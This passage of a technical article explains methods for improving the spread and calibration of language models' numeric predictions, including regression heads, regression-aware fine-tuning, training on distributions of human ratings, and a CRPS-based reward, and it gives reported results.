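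Rescaling is a poor way to repair a simulated survey because it exaggerates the differences between personas instead of adding variation among people who fit the same persona. In Suchecki and Florès's European survey, rescaling GPT-5-mini's answers to the full human standard deviation would raise the variance explained by the persona from 0.47 to about 0.73 of the human total, compared with 0.19 for real people. Adding random variation to each answer would at least add the missing spread within each persona, but the user would need to know how much people who fit that persona disagree.

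### Training a model to give better averages

Further training can make predictions more informative as well as correct their scale. The option that needs the least compute leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small component to turns its internal state into a number. Su and Lease's component, RELISH, has about 3.4 to 3.7 million parameters, at most 0.04% of the size of the models they tested. It repeatedly gathers information from all the input tokens before making a prediction. Because it doesn't generate digits, a preference for particular number tokens can't directly affect its output.

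Across six datasets and four models, RELISH's predictions had a 10.2% higher correlation with the true values than those of the next best method, which fine-tunes the model itself. RELISH's error, relative to the range of the scale, was 19.7% lower. It gives one best guess for each input, so it has no within-prompt spread. Its training minimises squared error, which favours predictions whose across-case spread matches the information they contain.

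The next best method was regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), which trains the model on the squared error of its average score rather than the error of each draw. If a model splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5 and the right score is 4, its average has no error, but every draw is off by 1. Penalising the average therefore doesn't force the model to concentrate on one number.

REAL extends this approach to models that reason before they answer. For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, and each leads to its own average score. Training encourages the reasoning that led to more accurate averages and also corrects the score probabilities directly. A second reward term favours a high probability for the correct score. REAL still penalises one kind of within-prompt spread, because the squared error rises when different pieces of reasoning lead to different averages.

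Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B's correlation after REAL training was 0.084 higher than after regression-aware supervised training and 0.183 higher than before any of this training. When they rewarded only exact matches, correlations fell sharply. If the right answer is 5, an exact-match reward is the same for a 4 as for a 1, so it doesn't move the model toward the closer answer. The higher correlations mean that REAL's scores distinguish better between texts, but they don't show whether the scores have the right spread.

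### Training on human disagreement

Most training sets have only one label per text, usually the most common rating, so they leave out the disagreement that a simulation of human raters has to reproduce.

Chen and colleagues trained judges on the whole distribution of human ratings instead. If three of five people rate a summary 4 and two rate it 3, the model learns to assign those scores probabilities of 60% and 40%. The training loss is α times the KL divergence from the human distribution plus (1 − α) times an ordinary loss on the most common rating. They added the second term to keep training stable.

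The second part also makes the distribution narrower than the human one. Minimising the combined loss gives

model's distribution = α × human distribution + (1 − α) × most common rating

With α = 0.8, the 60–40 split becomes 68–32. Only α = 1 reproduces the human split. The researchers chose α by testing values from 0 to 1.

Small panels of raters can also hide disagreement. If the population is evenly divided between two ratings, five raters will still all agree about 6% of the time, and the model would learn to predict no disagreement in those cases. Chen and colleagues therefore changed each human distribution slightly during training, choosing the change that made the model's current predictions score worst. This discourages the model from fitting the noise in a small sample.

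They tested the method on judgements of how two sentences relate, ratings of summaries and preferences between chatbot replies. They report that it matched the distribution of human labels better than training on single labels did, and predicted the most common human label more accurately. The method requires several ratings for each training example, which many datasets don't have.

### Rewarding several predictions together

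When each case has only one outcome, there is no human distribution to copy, but training can still reward a set of predictions for having the right amount of spread. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, do this with distribution-aware reward (DAR). The model makes 12 predictions for each input, and DAR calculates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of the whole set. Each prediction's reward is how much that score worsens when the prediction is removed.

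Suppose the true value is 5 and the model predicts 3, 4 and 8. A squared-error reward scores these predictions separately, as −4, −1 and −9, so training discourages the 8 most. Under DAR the rewards are 0.11, 0.36 and 0.36. The 8 gets the same reward as the 4 because it is the only prediction above the true value. The 3 gets less because it is largely redundant with the 4.

Park and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small tuned model, to compare DAR with supervised fine-tuning and with a squared-error reward. The model predicted the running time of programs on graphics chips, the memory use of Python programs, and three chemical properties of molecules. The table shows the SD of repeated predictions for one input and the CRPS, which they scaled separately for each task.

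| Task | SD: supervised | SD: squared error | SD: DAR | CRPS: supervised | CRPS: squared error | CRPS: DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time (milliseconds) | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.307 | 0.411 | 0.339 |
| Memory (bytes) | 2,070 | 0.002 | 303 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Solubility (log units) | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.255 | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.279 |
| Hydration energy (kcal/mol) | 0.317 | 0.179 | 0.311 | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.420 |
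| Lipophilicity (log units) | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.128 | 0.505 | 0.561 | 0.498 |

The squared-error reward produced the narrowest predictions on every task, as expected from theory. For memory use, repeated predictions differed by a tiny fraction of a byte, although their average error was about 29,800 bytes. DAR kept more spread and had a lower CRPS than the squared-error reward on all five tasks. Supervised fine-tuning had the lowest CRPS for running time. Park and colleagues attribute this to a few difficult cases on which DAR's narrower predictions did badly, and DAR did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning when they excluded the worst 2%.

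DAR also improved the average of the predictions. For running time, the rank correlation with the true values was 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the squared-error reward. For hydration energy, the typical error fell from 2.56 to 2.36. One reason may be that overestimates and underestimates partly cancel when averaged. For running time, the share of cases with both rose from 37.7% to 53.6%.

Rewarding variety directly worked less well. Adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward changed the running-time correlation from 0.60 to 0.59, and an entropy bonus reduced it to 0.52. Neither bonus depends on where the extra predictions fall, whereas CRPS rewards spread only when it improves the match with the outcome.

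Park and colleagues also tested 90% intervals, after applying the same correction to the spread of every model's predictions. The share of outcomes inside the intervals differed from 90% by an average of 42 percentage points for the squared-error reward, 15 for supervised fine-tuning and 3 for DAR.

DAR's good result depended on that correction. In a calibrated model, the SD of repeated predictions should roughly equal the typical error of their average. For lipophilicity, DAR's SD was 0.128 and its typical error was 0.776, so the uncorrected spread was about six times too small. It was nearly eight times too small for hydration energy and more than three times too small for solubility. One likely cause is that each training molecule has a single measured value. A model that memorises this value gets the best possible reward with no spread, and may then be overconfident about new molecules.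 To get reliable ranges from such a model, a user would still have to widen them using cases with known outcomes.
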